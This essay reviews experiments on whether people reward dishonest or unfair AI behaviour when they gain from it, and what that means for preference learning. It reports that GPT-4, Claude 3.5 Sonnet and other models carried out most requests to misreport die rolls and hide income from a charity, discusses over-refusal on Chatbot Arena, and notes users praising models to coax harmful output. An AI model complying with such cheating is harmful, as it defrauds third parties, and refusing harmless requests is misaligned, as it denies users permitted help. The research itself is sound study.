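Most people now instruct AI models in ordinary language. In Study 3, 390 participants wrote instructions of this kind for a human agent and for a machine agent, and also reported the rolls themselves. By their own account, participants requested at least some cheating in 25% of the instructions, about the same as with explicit rules and far below the rates for example data and the dial. Independent readers judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, so some participants may have understated what they wanted.

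This was less cheating than the theory might suggest. Köbis and colleagues had counted ordinary language among the methods that allow vague requests, yet most participants asked for honest reports. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to.

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4. The people could earn five cents for each roll they reported as the writer intended, up to 50 cents. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, they complied with 42% of the requests for full cheating, and GPT-4 complied with 93%.

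The human agents' behavior may tell us more about preference learning than the machine's does. They earned more by obeying, but someone else profited from the lie itself, and most of them did not fully comply. Independent annotators are in a somewhat similar position because they gain nothing from the tenant's fraud. This somewhat supports the idea that annotators would reject inflated letters more often than tenants do, although carrying out a lie is different from approving of one.

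The researchers also tested whether warnings could stop the models from cheating. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which they accessed in December 2024 and January 2025. Without a warning, Llama complied with 79% of the requests for full cheating and the other three with 98%. The researchers then added one of three messages:

- a general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate principles of fairness and integrity
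- a specific reminder that inaccurate reporting of die rolls is dishonest
- a ban, "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances"

They tested six versions, putting each message either in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message. GPT-4, the oldest model, became mostly honest under all six. The three newer models became mostly honest only when the ban came at the end of the user's message. The researchers acknowledge that a user who wants to cheat would be unlikely to add such a ban. A developer would also have to write a separate ban for every kind of misconduct.

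Köbis and colleagues suggest that the newer models may have resisted the warnings because developers had optimised them more strongly to please users. That would tie the result directly to preference learning, but they call the mechanism unclear and did not compare versions of a model before and after such training. All four models are also several generations old, so their compliance rates are weak evidence about current assistants. The user had requested the cheating in these tests, so they measured misuse rather than unprompted misconduct.

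### When a charity loses the money

When someone lies about a die roll, only the research budget loses money, and many participants may not have thought of it as a victim. Study 4 had a more obvious victim, the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income. A 35% tax on the declared income went to the Red Cross, and participants kept any undeclared income untaxed. They rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 on average on a seven-point scale, so most of them thought well of it.

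After excluding suspected bots and unusable instructions, the researchers had 695 participants, each of whom had written one instruction for a human agent and one for a machine. Of these 1,390 instructions, 78% asked the agent to declare all the income, 12% to hide part of it and 10% to hide all of it, so about a fifth would have taken money from a charity. The researchers had not expected the rates of dishonesty in the two tasks to match exactly, because the tasks differed, but cheating remained well above zero even with a popular charity as the victim.

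This time, participants did ask machines to be slightly more dishonest than humans. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0% of their income and a machine 82.9%. When told to hide everything, the human agents obeyed in 26% of cases and the models in 61%. Both declared the full income in 35% of cases, but the human agents often compromised by hiding only part of the money, which the models rarely did. Adding a ban to the user's message was again the most effective warning, while a specific reminder in the system prompt had no detectable effect.

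The most useful experiment for the tenant's case would have combined the charity with example data, so that participants could train a program to cheat the Red Cross without writing the request down. Köbis and colleagues used only written instructions in the tax study, so we don't know how much of the participants' concern for the charity would remain if their choice were easier to deny.

### Training an algorithm by dividing money

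The participants in the dice studies chose from existing data. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), people produced the training data themselves by dividing money.

The researchers used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to split money and the other has to accept. They paired up participants at a German university, had both members of each pair complete the same tedious tasks, and then randomly made one of them the dictator. In each of 30 rounds, the dictator chose between two ways of splitting the money. The selfish option always gave the dictator at least as much as the other option. An algorithm then learned from these 30 choices and made a 31st choice on the dictator's behalf. All participants knew this from the start. The researchers paid out one of the 30 rounds, picked at random, and the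 algorithm's choice as well, so what the dictator taught the algorithm affected the payout about as much as the dictator's own choices did.

The most relevant rounds are those with a conflict of interest, where one option paid the dictator more and the other paid the receiver more. The table shows how often dictators chose selfishly in these rounds. It also includes results from a companion experiment with the same baseline group, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022).

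| Arrangement | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| The dictator alone trains an algorithm that decides for the dictator's own pair (baseline) | 66% |
| The choices also help train an algorithm for a future pair | 68% |
| As above, and the dictator earns half of what the future dictator gets | 73% |
| As above, but with a 50% chance of earning half of what the future receiver gets instead | 48% |
| Baseline, but with a 50% chance that the algorithm's payments to dictator and receiver swap | 58% |
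| The dictator alone trains an algorithm that decides only for strangers | 69% |
| The dictator supplies half of the training data | 80% |
| The dictator supplies 1% of the training data | 80% |

Telling dictators that their choices would affect future strangers made no measurable difference (68% against 66%). They also did not become significantly more selfish when they could profit a second time from a selfish algorithm. They became much more generous only when they might end up with the receiver's share of the future payment.

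Self-interest alone does not explain that generosity. According to Klockmann and colleagues, a dictator who cared only about money would have chosen selfishly in 80% of all 30 rounds under this arrangement, but the actual dictators did so in 59%. They also spent about 41% more time on each decision than those who were certain of getting the dictator's share. The researchers compare the arrangement to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing what position they will hold in it.

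A tenant usually does know, because the insurer pays for the camera, the tenant gets the money, and they cannot change places. If tenants behaved like these dictators, telling them about the insurer's loss would not change their ratings much. But the experiment had only about 30 dictators in each group, enough to detect a difference of roughly seven percentage points across all rounds, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect from the reminder.

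### One trainer among many

The last two rows of the table are closer to how developers collect ratings. On a site like Chatbot Arena, no single voter has much influence on what a model learns. Klockmann and colleagues tested whether people choose differently when they have less influence. Dictators who supplied all of the algorithm's data chose selfishly in 66% of the conflict rounds. Those who supplied half of the data and those who supplied 1% both did so in 80%.

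One possible explanation is purely financial. When a dictator's choices make up 1% of the data, those choices hardly affect what the algorithm will pay that dictator later. The immediate payment then matters relatively more, and the dictator might take more of it to compensate. To test this, the researchers had another group train an algorithm that decided only for strangers, while someone else's choices determined their own later payment. These dictators had no financial reason to teach the algorithm generosity or selfishness, but were fully responsible for what it did to the strangers. They chose selfishly 69% of the time, about as often as the baseline group. The researchers conclude that a weaker sense of responsibility caused the change. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion and describes the resulting algorithms as favouring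 selfish decisions.

This result is odd because, under every arrangement, the researchers paid out one of the dictator's own 30 choices directly to the receiver. The dictator was solely responsible for that payment, however many other people trained the algorithm, yet dictators with a small share of the training data treated their own receivers worse. Perhaps they felt like one of many even when making a decision that was theirs alone. Or perhaps people behave better than usual when they are a machine's only teacher, and adding other trainers removed that effect. The experiment had no group whose choices weren't used for training, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

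For a rater, the excuse is also accurate. In the earlier example of a thousand tenants with identical preferences, one tenant's click makes no difference, and if tenants behave like the dictators, many will act on that excuse.

This may carry over to real ratings only to a limited extent, because the participants knew that they were training an algorithm and how much of its data they supplied. Someone who taps a thumbs-up in a chatbot may not think about training at all, and would then have no sense of responsibility to dilute. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak, with 29 to 34 dictators in each group. The groups differed less across all 30 rounds than in the conflict rounds, at 70% for sole trainers, 77% for those who supplied half the data and 79% for those who supplied 1%. With controls for age, gender and field of study, these differences were significant only at the 10% level.

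### Giving up money to teach fairness

In another series of experiments, people gave up money to make a machine fairer. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people commonly reject offers they consider unfair.

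All participants played as responders and received offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from other people. In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their decisions would train an AI that they would face in a later session, and 103 were told nothing about training. Those training the AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3). They may have done this for their own gain, since an AI that had learned to make fair offers would pay them more in the later session. The second experiment therefore added a group who trained an AI that only other people would face. This group also rejected more unfair offers than people who were not training an AI, and as many as those who expected to face the AI themselves.

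*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found the same pattern in five experiments. Participants who had trained an AI also kept rejecting more offers in a later session, although the researchers had told them that their choices no longer trained anything. The researchers describe this as a habit. People who rate responses for training might likewise keep judging by the same standard elsewhere, but no one has tested that.

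Being fair cost the participants very little. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers paid 5% of the amount from one of the 24 rounds, picked at random. Rejecting a $3 offer therefore cost 15 cents if that round was picked and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of less than one cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might act differently with more money at stake. In other studies, responders accepted more unfair offers when the sums were larger.

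The trainers' motives are also unclear. They saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about AI training in every round, while the control group saw neither, so some may simply have felt watched. They did not know how the AI would learn from their choices. Kool acknowledged in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, Washington University in St. Louis, that the team had not asked participants about their motives. The reminders may just have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought for the people who would later face the AI.

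A follow-up experiment made this explanation more plausible. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) had participants train an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. Some participants would later make offers to the AI they had trained. By accepting low offers during training, they could have earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. The participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on working out what would earn them the most.

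### Whether the results conflict

Whether the trainer gains or loses from the bad behaviour may explain why these experiments seem to disagree. A false die report benefits the trainer, and about half of those who chose training data in the dice study picked a dishonest dataset. The dictators, who also stood to gain, taught their algorithm to be selfish. In the ultimatum game, a low offer hurts the responder, who is also the trainer, and responders gave up money to teach fairness.

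The same person could therefore reject a $2 offer and choose the dataset full of sixes. Both results would occur if people dislike being treated unfairly but mind unfairness less when it benefits them. Such tenants would give a low rating to a chatbot that helped the insurer underpay them and a high rating to one that added the camera. Training on their ratings would make the model fairer to users and less fair to everyone else.

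Financial self-interest cannot explain two findings from the ultimatum game. Responders trained an AI to be fair even when only strangers would face it, and they kept rejecting low offers when doing so made the AI harder for them to exploit later. But in both cases the responder had just received an unfair offer and could have rejected it out of anger at the proposer, teaching the AI fairness in the process. A dictator who wants to teach fairness has no such anger and must give up money for someone else's benefit. Dictators chose as selfishly as before when Klockmann and colleagues told them about future strangers.

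The experiments also differ in ways unrelated to who gets hurt. Being fair cost a responder less than a cent on average, whereas participants in the dictator games took home about €13 or €14 each. Treiman and colleagues compared people who trained an AI with people who did not, but every dictator trained an algorithm. Training may have made the dictators more generous, but the design could not show this. Treiman and colleagues say it is unclear whether their result would hold in the dictator game.

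Researchers could separate these explanations by having people train an AI that makes offers to strangers on their behalf. The game, stakes and offers could stay the same, except that the trainer would now profit from unfair offers. If trainers who had rejected a $2 offer to themselves then rewarded the AI for offering a stranger $2, their earlier rejections would be hard to attribute to a general wish for fair machines.

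## What survey respondents say when they or their party gain

Survey researchers can test the effect of gain by showing people the same kind of unfair act by an AI and varying who benefits. *When AI is fairer than humans* (Miazek and Bocian, 2025) reports three such experiments, in which 1,880 Americans judged financial decisions made by an AI or a human. Participants gained from the decision, lost by it or had no stake in it, depending on their group.

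In the first two experiments, participants considered an unfair decision-maker fairer and more moral when the decision benefited them than when it benefited others. In the third, fairness conflicted with personal gain, and participants thought better of a decision-maker who had been unfair in their favour than of one who had been fair at their expense. The tenant faces much the same conflict, since the inflated letter would bring the tenant $1,500 more than the truthful one.

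The bias was weaker when the decision-maker was an AI. Miazek and Bocian attribute this to participants liking the AI less and thinking it had less of a mind. If they are right, people may be more lenient towards a chatbot that seems warm and humanlike than towards one that does not, though this is a guess.

These results don't show that participants approved of the unfair decisions. Someone who rates a decision 3 instead of 2 on a seven-point fairness scale still thinks it was unfair. Participants judged fairness and morality, whereas raters usually say which response is better. A tenant could consider the inflated letter dishonest and still choose it, so moral judgements may understate how much gain affects people's choices.

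People show a similar bias when judging wrongdoers in general. Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, found that teaching participants about the bias eliminated it in a study of 668 people. Holding participants accountable for their judgements did not weaken it in three further studies with 2,239 people, and a fifth study found no evidence that the two had a combined effect. Lu and colleagues suspect that accountability does little when no outsider checks the judgement and it has no consequences.

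People can also blame the AI. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2024) reports that people hold AI morally responsible for their own transgressions but not for those of others. A tenant who sends the inflated letter might blame the chatbot for the camera, but consider another tenant a fraud for sending a similar letter.

### Good news and bad news from an algorithm

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, illustrate how much a personal gain can affect judgments of fairness. They told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, that the site was trying out an algorithm to decide who would get "Masters" status, which opens up better-paid work. Each worker saw a table of the algorithm's error rates. In one version, the rates were nearly equal across groups. In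 the other, the algorithm made errors on 10.7% of women but 2.6% of men, and on 0.7% of white workers but around 6% of Asian and Hispanic workers. The workers then submitted their IDs and received a pass or a fail, which the researchers had assigned at random.

Among the 579 workers in the analysis, failing lowered the algorithm's fairness rating by 1.03 points on a seven-point scale, while unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. By these estimates, workers who passed under the biased algorithm rated it about 0.6 points fairer than workers who failed under the unbiased one. Wang and colleagues warn that anyone who uses feedback from users to judge an algorithm's fairness must account for this effect.

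The penalty for bias also depended on who had built the algorithm. It was about one point when an outside company built it and close to zero when the organisation's own staff did. The error rates were the same in both cases, so workers' concern for the people the algorithm misjudged depended heavily on a detail that did not reduce the harm.

But the workers who passed did not profit from the algorithm's bias, since its errors on other groups did not help them pass. The tenant's $1,500, by contrast, comes directly from the insurer. The experiment therefore shows that people think well of a system that gives them a good result, but not whether they would excuse a wrong that they profited from, which might be harder.

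In six experiments on workplace decisions with 2,794 people, Choi and Chao (2024, *For Me or Against Me?*) found that people considered an unfavourable decision fairer when it came from an AI than from a human, partly because they thought of AI as unemotional. Reminding them that AI can be biased narrowed the difference. In one experiment, students imagined being interns in a dispute that either a human resources manager or an AI would settle.

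None of these decisions involved misconduct, but the findings suggest another explanation for the weaker bias that Miazek and Bocian found in judgments of AI. The gap between winners and losers may shrink because losers resent an AI less, while winners remain just as lenient. If so, the smaller gap would be little help to a developer whose raters are mostly winners.

Choi and Chao also start from a theory that seems relevant to ratings. They expect people who receive bad news to examine whoever made the decision, and people who receive good news to accept it without much thought. A tenant who reads "$2,400" may feel no urge to go through the list of damaged items, and so may not notice the camera. The tenant would then fail to penalise the fraud, but not because they preferred it.

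### Approving of one machine and choosing another

People can also give different answers about the same machine depending on whether the question is moral or practical. In the best-known example, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) surveyed Americans about self-driving cars for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, and wanted others to buy them, but they themselves preferred cars that would protect their passengers regardless of the harm to others. They also disliked the idea of a law requiring cars to sacrifice passengers to save more people, and said such a law would make them less willing to buy a self-driving car.

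The two survey questions resemble instructions that a developer might give to raters, although the respondents were choosing between hypothetical cars, and protecting a car's passengers is not necessarily misconduct. Raters who are asked which letter is more ethical give a moral opinion, as respondents did when asked which cars are right. Asking raters which letter they would rather receive is closer to asking which car they would ride in. In 2022, OpenAI's annotators had to use a question of this second kind to settle borderline cases. Most feedback buttons come with neither question, so users decide for themselves what a thumbs-up means.

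### When the respondent's party gains

People may also excuse misconduct that helps a group they belong to. *Partisan or Principled?* (Teas, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 2,352 people, using misconduct by human politicians rather than AI. *Both Democrats and Republicans justify undemocratic actions that help their party* (Petrova, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, participants read about officials who cut the time allowed for voting by mail, ignored warnings about hacked voting machines or vetoed a popular bill from the other party. In the second, a governor closed polling places, or a president barred members of a domestic political group from office by labelling the group as terrorist. The misconduct stayed the same across versions, but whether it helped the reader's party, hurt it or had no partisan effect varied at random.

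Both Democrats and Republicans opposed the violations less when their own side benefited. In the first experiment, the benefit swayed Republicans more than Democrats. In the second, which used different violations, the two parties reacted almost identically. Teas attributes the earlier difference largely to years of political fighting over mail-in voting.

The wording of the question mattered here too. In the first experiment, Republicans rated the violations that helped them as fair, but not as more democratic. They seem to have known that the violations broke democratic norms but considered them acceptable in political competition. A rater might similarly agree that a letter is dishonest and still call it a good letter.

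Partisans bend their standards when their own party holds power, but most start out firmly opposed to violations of democratic norms. *It's Not Just Trump* found that between 2006 and 2021 Americans of both parties were more supportive of norm violations when their own party held the presidency. In *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, a study of American attitudes towards democratic norms, a majority of each party opposed every violation it asked about. Only 17.2% of Democrats and 21.6% of Republicans supported one violation, and fewer supported two.

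For preference learning, it matters whether this bending leads most raters to prefer the dishonest response. Suppose a gain to their side reduces the share of raters who reject a dishonest response from 90% to 70%. The reward model would still score dishonesty below honesty, but the gap would shrink from 2.20 to 0.85. At a β of 1, training would then reduce the dishonesty rate from 5% to 2.2% instead of 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but most of the survey evidence also suggests that a gain weakens the penalty for dishonesty without turning it into a reward.

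### Deceptive campaigns and the missing penalty

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports three studies of partisan reactions to misconduct involving AI, conducted during 2024 with more than 7,600 American respondents. The AI was a tool that campaigns used, for example to make deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people), so respondents were judging a party rather than a chatbot.

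In the first study, 1,199 people judged various uses of AI in campaigns. Five of the uses were deceptive, including fake videos of opponents, misleading robocalls and bots posing as ordinary citizens, and between 64% and 70% of respondents considered each one a violation of norms. But 53% said the same about using AI to transcribe recordings and 55% about using it for writing, so part of the disapproval was evidently aimed at AI in politics in general.

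In the second study, different groups read about deceptive, organisational or outreach uses of AI. Those who read about deception were more worried and more likely to see a violation. Their opinions of the parties did not differ significantly from those of the other groups.

The third study tested this more directly with 1,489 Democrats, 1,485 Republicans and 1,477 independents. Some read about deceptive AI use by Democratic candidates, others read about deceptive AI use by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Supporters of both parties recognised their own party's behaviour as a norm violation, yet they liked the party no less than the control group did. Opponents and independents did not rate the party significantly lower either. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether a substantial change can be ruled out, and found no substantial shift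 in any group.

Respondents said they disliked the deception, and the results do not suggest that supporters approved of it. Their opinion of the party did not fall, but it did not rise either, as it should have if they had welcomed a trick that helped their side.

It is less clear why respondents didn't penalise the party. Jungherr and colleagues point to partisan loyalty, which makes people reluctant to punish their own side, but that doesn't explain why independents and opponents didn't penalise it either. Opponents may have already disliked the party so much that their opinion could hardly fall further, but this doesn't explain the independents. A simpler possibility is that a short text about a campaign trick has little effect on voters' views compared with everything else they know about a party. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of gain, because people who gained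 nothing reacted in the same way.

It does illustrate a problem with overall ratings. As with the tenant's letter, they don't record objections that leave the overall verdict unchanged. To find out whether voters approve of deception, researchers would need matched pairs here too, each with a deceptive and an honest message from the same party.

The respondents' disapproval did affect their views on regulation. In the second study, 29% of the control group supported a complete halt to AI development, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. Democrats in the third study also became more supportive of a halt, whichever party had used the AI deceptively. A company could similarly lose public support over its model's behaviour while its users' ratings stay the same.

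### Trusting an AI that takes your side

Political agreement affects how people judge an AI even when it has done nothing for them. In Liu and Moore (2025), *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, 804 people read about an AI that had flagged unusual decisions by a bank manager or a judge. In one scenario, the manager had rejected unusually many mortgage applications from same-sex couples, which liberals would be more likely to object to. In another, the judge had ruled against corporations in pollution cases unusually often, which would bother conservatives more.

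Participants were more willing to act on the AI's verdict when it fitted their politics. In the first of the three experiments, the average participant was 0.59 standard deviations less willing to act on a conservative verdict than on a liberal one. For someone about one standard deviation more conservative than average, the gap was about 0.28. The samples leaned to the left, which helps explain why participants were more willing to act on liberal verdicts overall. Effects on trust and perceived fairness were less consistent. They were not clear in the first experiment but appeared in the second. In the third, they appeared in every case except trust in the environmental scenarios.

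No one in these stories gained money from the AI, and the AI did nothing wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would excuse an AI that lied for their cause. Liu and Moore point out that agreement isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who believes that banks often discriminate against same-sex couples has a reason to find the AI's warning plausible. Still, the experiments suggest that raters with shared politics may overlook the same things, even if none of them has a personal stake in the answer.

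### Opposing groups rate the same answers

A developer might deal with one-sided ratings by collecting ratings from both sides. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how opposing groups react to the same AI answers. Their dataset, PARETO, covers 20 contested American policy issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. They adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each. Five came from different models answering in their usual way. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one with a short paragraph for each side.

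The study had 7,434 participants, all from the United States. Each gave their position on four issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They rated every answer on seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 evaluations. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
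|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People clearly preferred answers that took their side, but their approval was only about 0.06 points lower when they got a balanced answer instead. Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

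Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average between the one-sided and the balanced answers. People found an answer that argued only their own side about as fair as one that gave both sides. This resembles what Miazek and Bocian found with money and Teas with politicians. Asking raters to judge fairness may therefore do little to correct for their loyalties.

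The mix of raters could determine which answer scores highest. If half of them come from each side, the one-sided answers average about 0.61 and the balanced answer almost 0.69. If they all come from one side, the answer that argues for that side does best. However, arguing a case is not misconduct, and the only benefit to partisan participants was support for their cause.

Stray and colleagues propose that an AI should give the answer with the highest approval that both sides share equally. To define this, they first discard every answer that another answer beats on one side without doing worse on the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier $\mathcal{P}$. From these they choose the one with the smallest difference between the two sides' approval scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

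$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \left| s_1(y) - s_2(y) \right|$$

They call this maximum equal approval. Without the first step, an answer that both sides dislike equally would count as perfectly balanced. In PARETO, the balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other type of answer did so on more than 15%.

### When the harmed group has no raters

Balanced approval could protect an injured party quite well if that party takes part. Suppose tenants rate the truthful letter 0.6 and the inflated one 0.8, while insurance staff rate them 0.8 and 0.1. Both letters are on the frontier, and the rule picks the truthful one because the two sides differ by only 0.2 on it, compared with 0.7 on the inflated one. The number of insurance staff doesn't matter, because each side's average counts equally. In standard RLHF, by contrast, an insurer that supplied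 one rating in a hundred barely changed the outcome.

Suppose the two sides are tenants from two political parties, and no one from the insurance industry rates the letters. Both groups give the truthful letter 0.6 and the inflated one 0.8. The truthful letter drops out in the first step because both groups rate the inflated one higher, and the inflated letter then wins with a difference of zero between the groups. Balancing the raters by party does not protect the insurer, because tenants from both parties agree about who should get the money.

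A rule that also counts the insurer's approval could still favor a small fraud. If tenants and insurance staff both gave 0.7 to a letter with only a few invented dollars, it would beat the truthful letter, on which their ratings differ by 0.2. Seeking equal approval means treating the wish to cheat and the wish not to be cheated as two positions to reconcile. That makes sense for a dispute about taxes, where both sides may have a reasonable case. Stray and colleagues developed the idea for such disputes, not for fraud, so a developer would need a separate rule against dishonesty before applying it to insurance letters.

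They do expect the method to discourage deception in political answers, because people will object when the other side's arguments are misleading, but they leave this for future research. The method can only discourage deception if raters notice it and lower their ratings because of it. Jungherr and colleagues pointed out the deception to their participants, and even opponents did not lower their opinion of the party. Raters may be stricter with a single answer, since it is easier to mark down than a whole party, but that needs testing.

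It is also unclear who should count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest giving a place to any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least $1/k$ of the population, where $k$ is the number of sides. With ten sides, the threshold would be a tenth. This works for large political minorities, but a landlord whose tenant sends a false complaint would never qualify, however much they lost. On immigration, the population would not include people abroad who hope to move to the country.

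Recruiting injured parties as raters is even harder when requests are private. The injured party may be an insurer in one conversation and a former partner in the next, and usually doesn't know the conversation took place. A developer could ask other people to rate on the injured party's behalf, but the ratings would then depend on how well those people understood the harm and how much they cared about it.

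## What real user ratings reward

Researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of users' ratings of answers to their own requests. The data do not record whether an answer cost anyone else money, so nobody has a direct count of how often users reward misconduct that benefits them. The ratings do show how users react when a model refuses a request, writes something toxic, takes over a personal decision or assures them that they were right.

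### How voters treat refusals

By January 2024, more than 90,000 people had voted on Chatbot Arena, according to Chiang and colleagues. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from the site, each with a single prompt and answers from two models. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them that reached 88% accuracy, and used it to label the rest. The labels included ethical refusals, where the model declines a request because it seems unsafe, illegal or inappropriate, and technical refusals, where the model lacks the ability or the information to answer, such as today's gold price.

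| Type of answer | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Ethical refusal of a prompt not flagged as unsafe | 7% | 55% | 38% |
| Ethical refusal of a flagged prompt | 11% | 43% | 45% |
| Ethical refusal of a prompt flagged as illicit | 15% | 34% | 51% |

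Ethical refusals won less than a quarter as often as ordinary answers, and only 4% of the time when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Voters were far more tolerant of answers that voiced an ethical concern but still did the task, which won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Longer refusals did better than short ones.

Many of these votes had little to do with serious harm. Pasch checked the prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 30% of those that led to an ethical refusal. The others included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, and a voter could reasonably find it silly to refuse these.

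Refusals did better when the tool had flagged the prompt, especially as a request for help with something illegal. Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept a refusal more readily when they can see a good reason. But a refusal can also avoid losing because the other model refused too. Just over half of the votes on refusals of illicit requests were ties, so this probably explains part of the improvement. Even for illicit requests, refusals lost more than twice as often as they won.

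AI judges picked ethical refusals much more often than human voters did on the same Arena comparisons: 31% of the time for GPT-4o and 27% for Llama 3 70B, compared with 8% for humans. The AI judges declared fewer ties, which raises the win rate of every type of answer, but their ratio of wins to losses for ethical refusals was also higher, at 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for Llama 3 70B, compared with 0.16 for humans. Human voters penalised ethical refusals more than technical ones, whereas both AI judges penalised technical refusals more.

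An AI judge resembles an independent rater in one way: it doesn't benefit from the answer. But developers had trained both of these models to refuse some requests, so the judges may have favoured answers like their own. Both models are old, and newer ones may judge differently.

### Wanting an answer or wanting a harmful one

A vote against a refusal could mean that the voter wanted something harmful, or just that the voter wanted an answer. People dislike refusals even when the request is proper. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people true answers, false answers and, in most groups, refusals to general-knowledge questions. Participants were most satisfied with the true answers, then the false ones, then the refusals. They rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones, and nobody gained anything from the errors. If people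 prefer an answer they doubt to no answer, much of the penalty for refusals on Arena could arise without any approval of misconduct.

*EvalTree* (2025) looked at Arena comparisons in which a moderation tool had flagged only one of the two answers as toxic. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 51% of these and the non-toxic one in 28%, and the rest were ties. But the non-toxic answer was often a refusal, so voters may have been rejecting the refusal rather than favoring toxicity.

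Movva, Milli and colleagues came closer to separating the two motives in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025). They took seven datasets and removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems. For each dataset, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to break down the differences between paired answers into at most 32 recurring features. A language model described each feature in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

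On Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature there. Avoiding sexual content lowered it by 14 points, and that effect stayed the same when the researchers removed every comparison in which either model had refused, so these voters evidently liked the content itself. This shows that users will reward something developers try to prevent, but sexual roleplay usually has no victim, so the result doesn't show that they will reward harm to other people. A similar test for fraud would need matched pairs like the tenant's two letters.

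The votes also affect what a reward model learns. A reward model that Movva and colleagues trained on Arena data chose correctly in only 8.9% of safety tests, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, by contrast, an answer lost 14 points if it engaged with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own prompts, just as Arena voters do, so self-rating alone can't explain the difference. But the crowdworkers were paid to help build a dataset that was partly about harmlessness, and they had no use for the answers, whereas an Arena visitor who asks for something illegal may want it.

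Other analyses also suggest that Arena is unusual. According to *Feedback Forensics* (2025), general Arena votes showed roughly no preference for less harmful answers or for answers that raised ethical considerations. Votes in PRISM and in MultiPref, which combines expert and non-expert judgements, favoured both. In the preference data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), raters were somewhat more likely to reject toxic answers, and refusals made little difference.

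Users sometimes praise a model to manipulate it rather than to express approval. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) studied how users responded to answers in real conversations from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than others. The researchers read through these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for not refusing an improper request, often to coax it into further harmful tasks. In training data, such praise would look the same as sincere approval.

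Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in these conversations and were about as common among answers that users praised as among those they criticised. This seems at odds with the heavy penalty for refusals on Arena. One likely reason is that Arena voters see a second model doing the task alongside the refusal, while users in an ordinary chat see only the refusal.

### Gentler ways to decline

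Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether the way a model declines a request affects users' ratings. Each of 480 participants rated eight answers, for a total of 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded innocent, and the researchers told participants to imagine a good or bad motive for asking them. For example, someone asking for classic jokes either was collecting them for a coffee-table book or wanted to offend people with them.

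The model responded in one of five ways:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information on a safer topic
- partial compliance, which gave only vague, general information without mentioning that anything was missing
- full compliance

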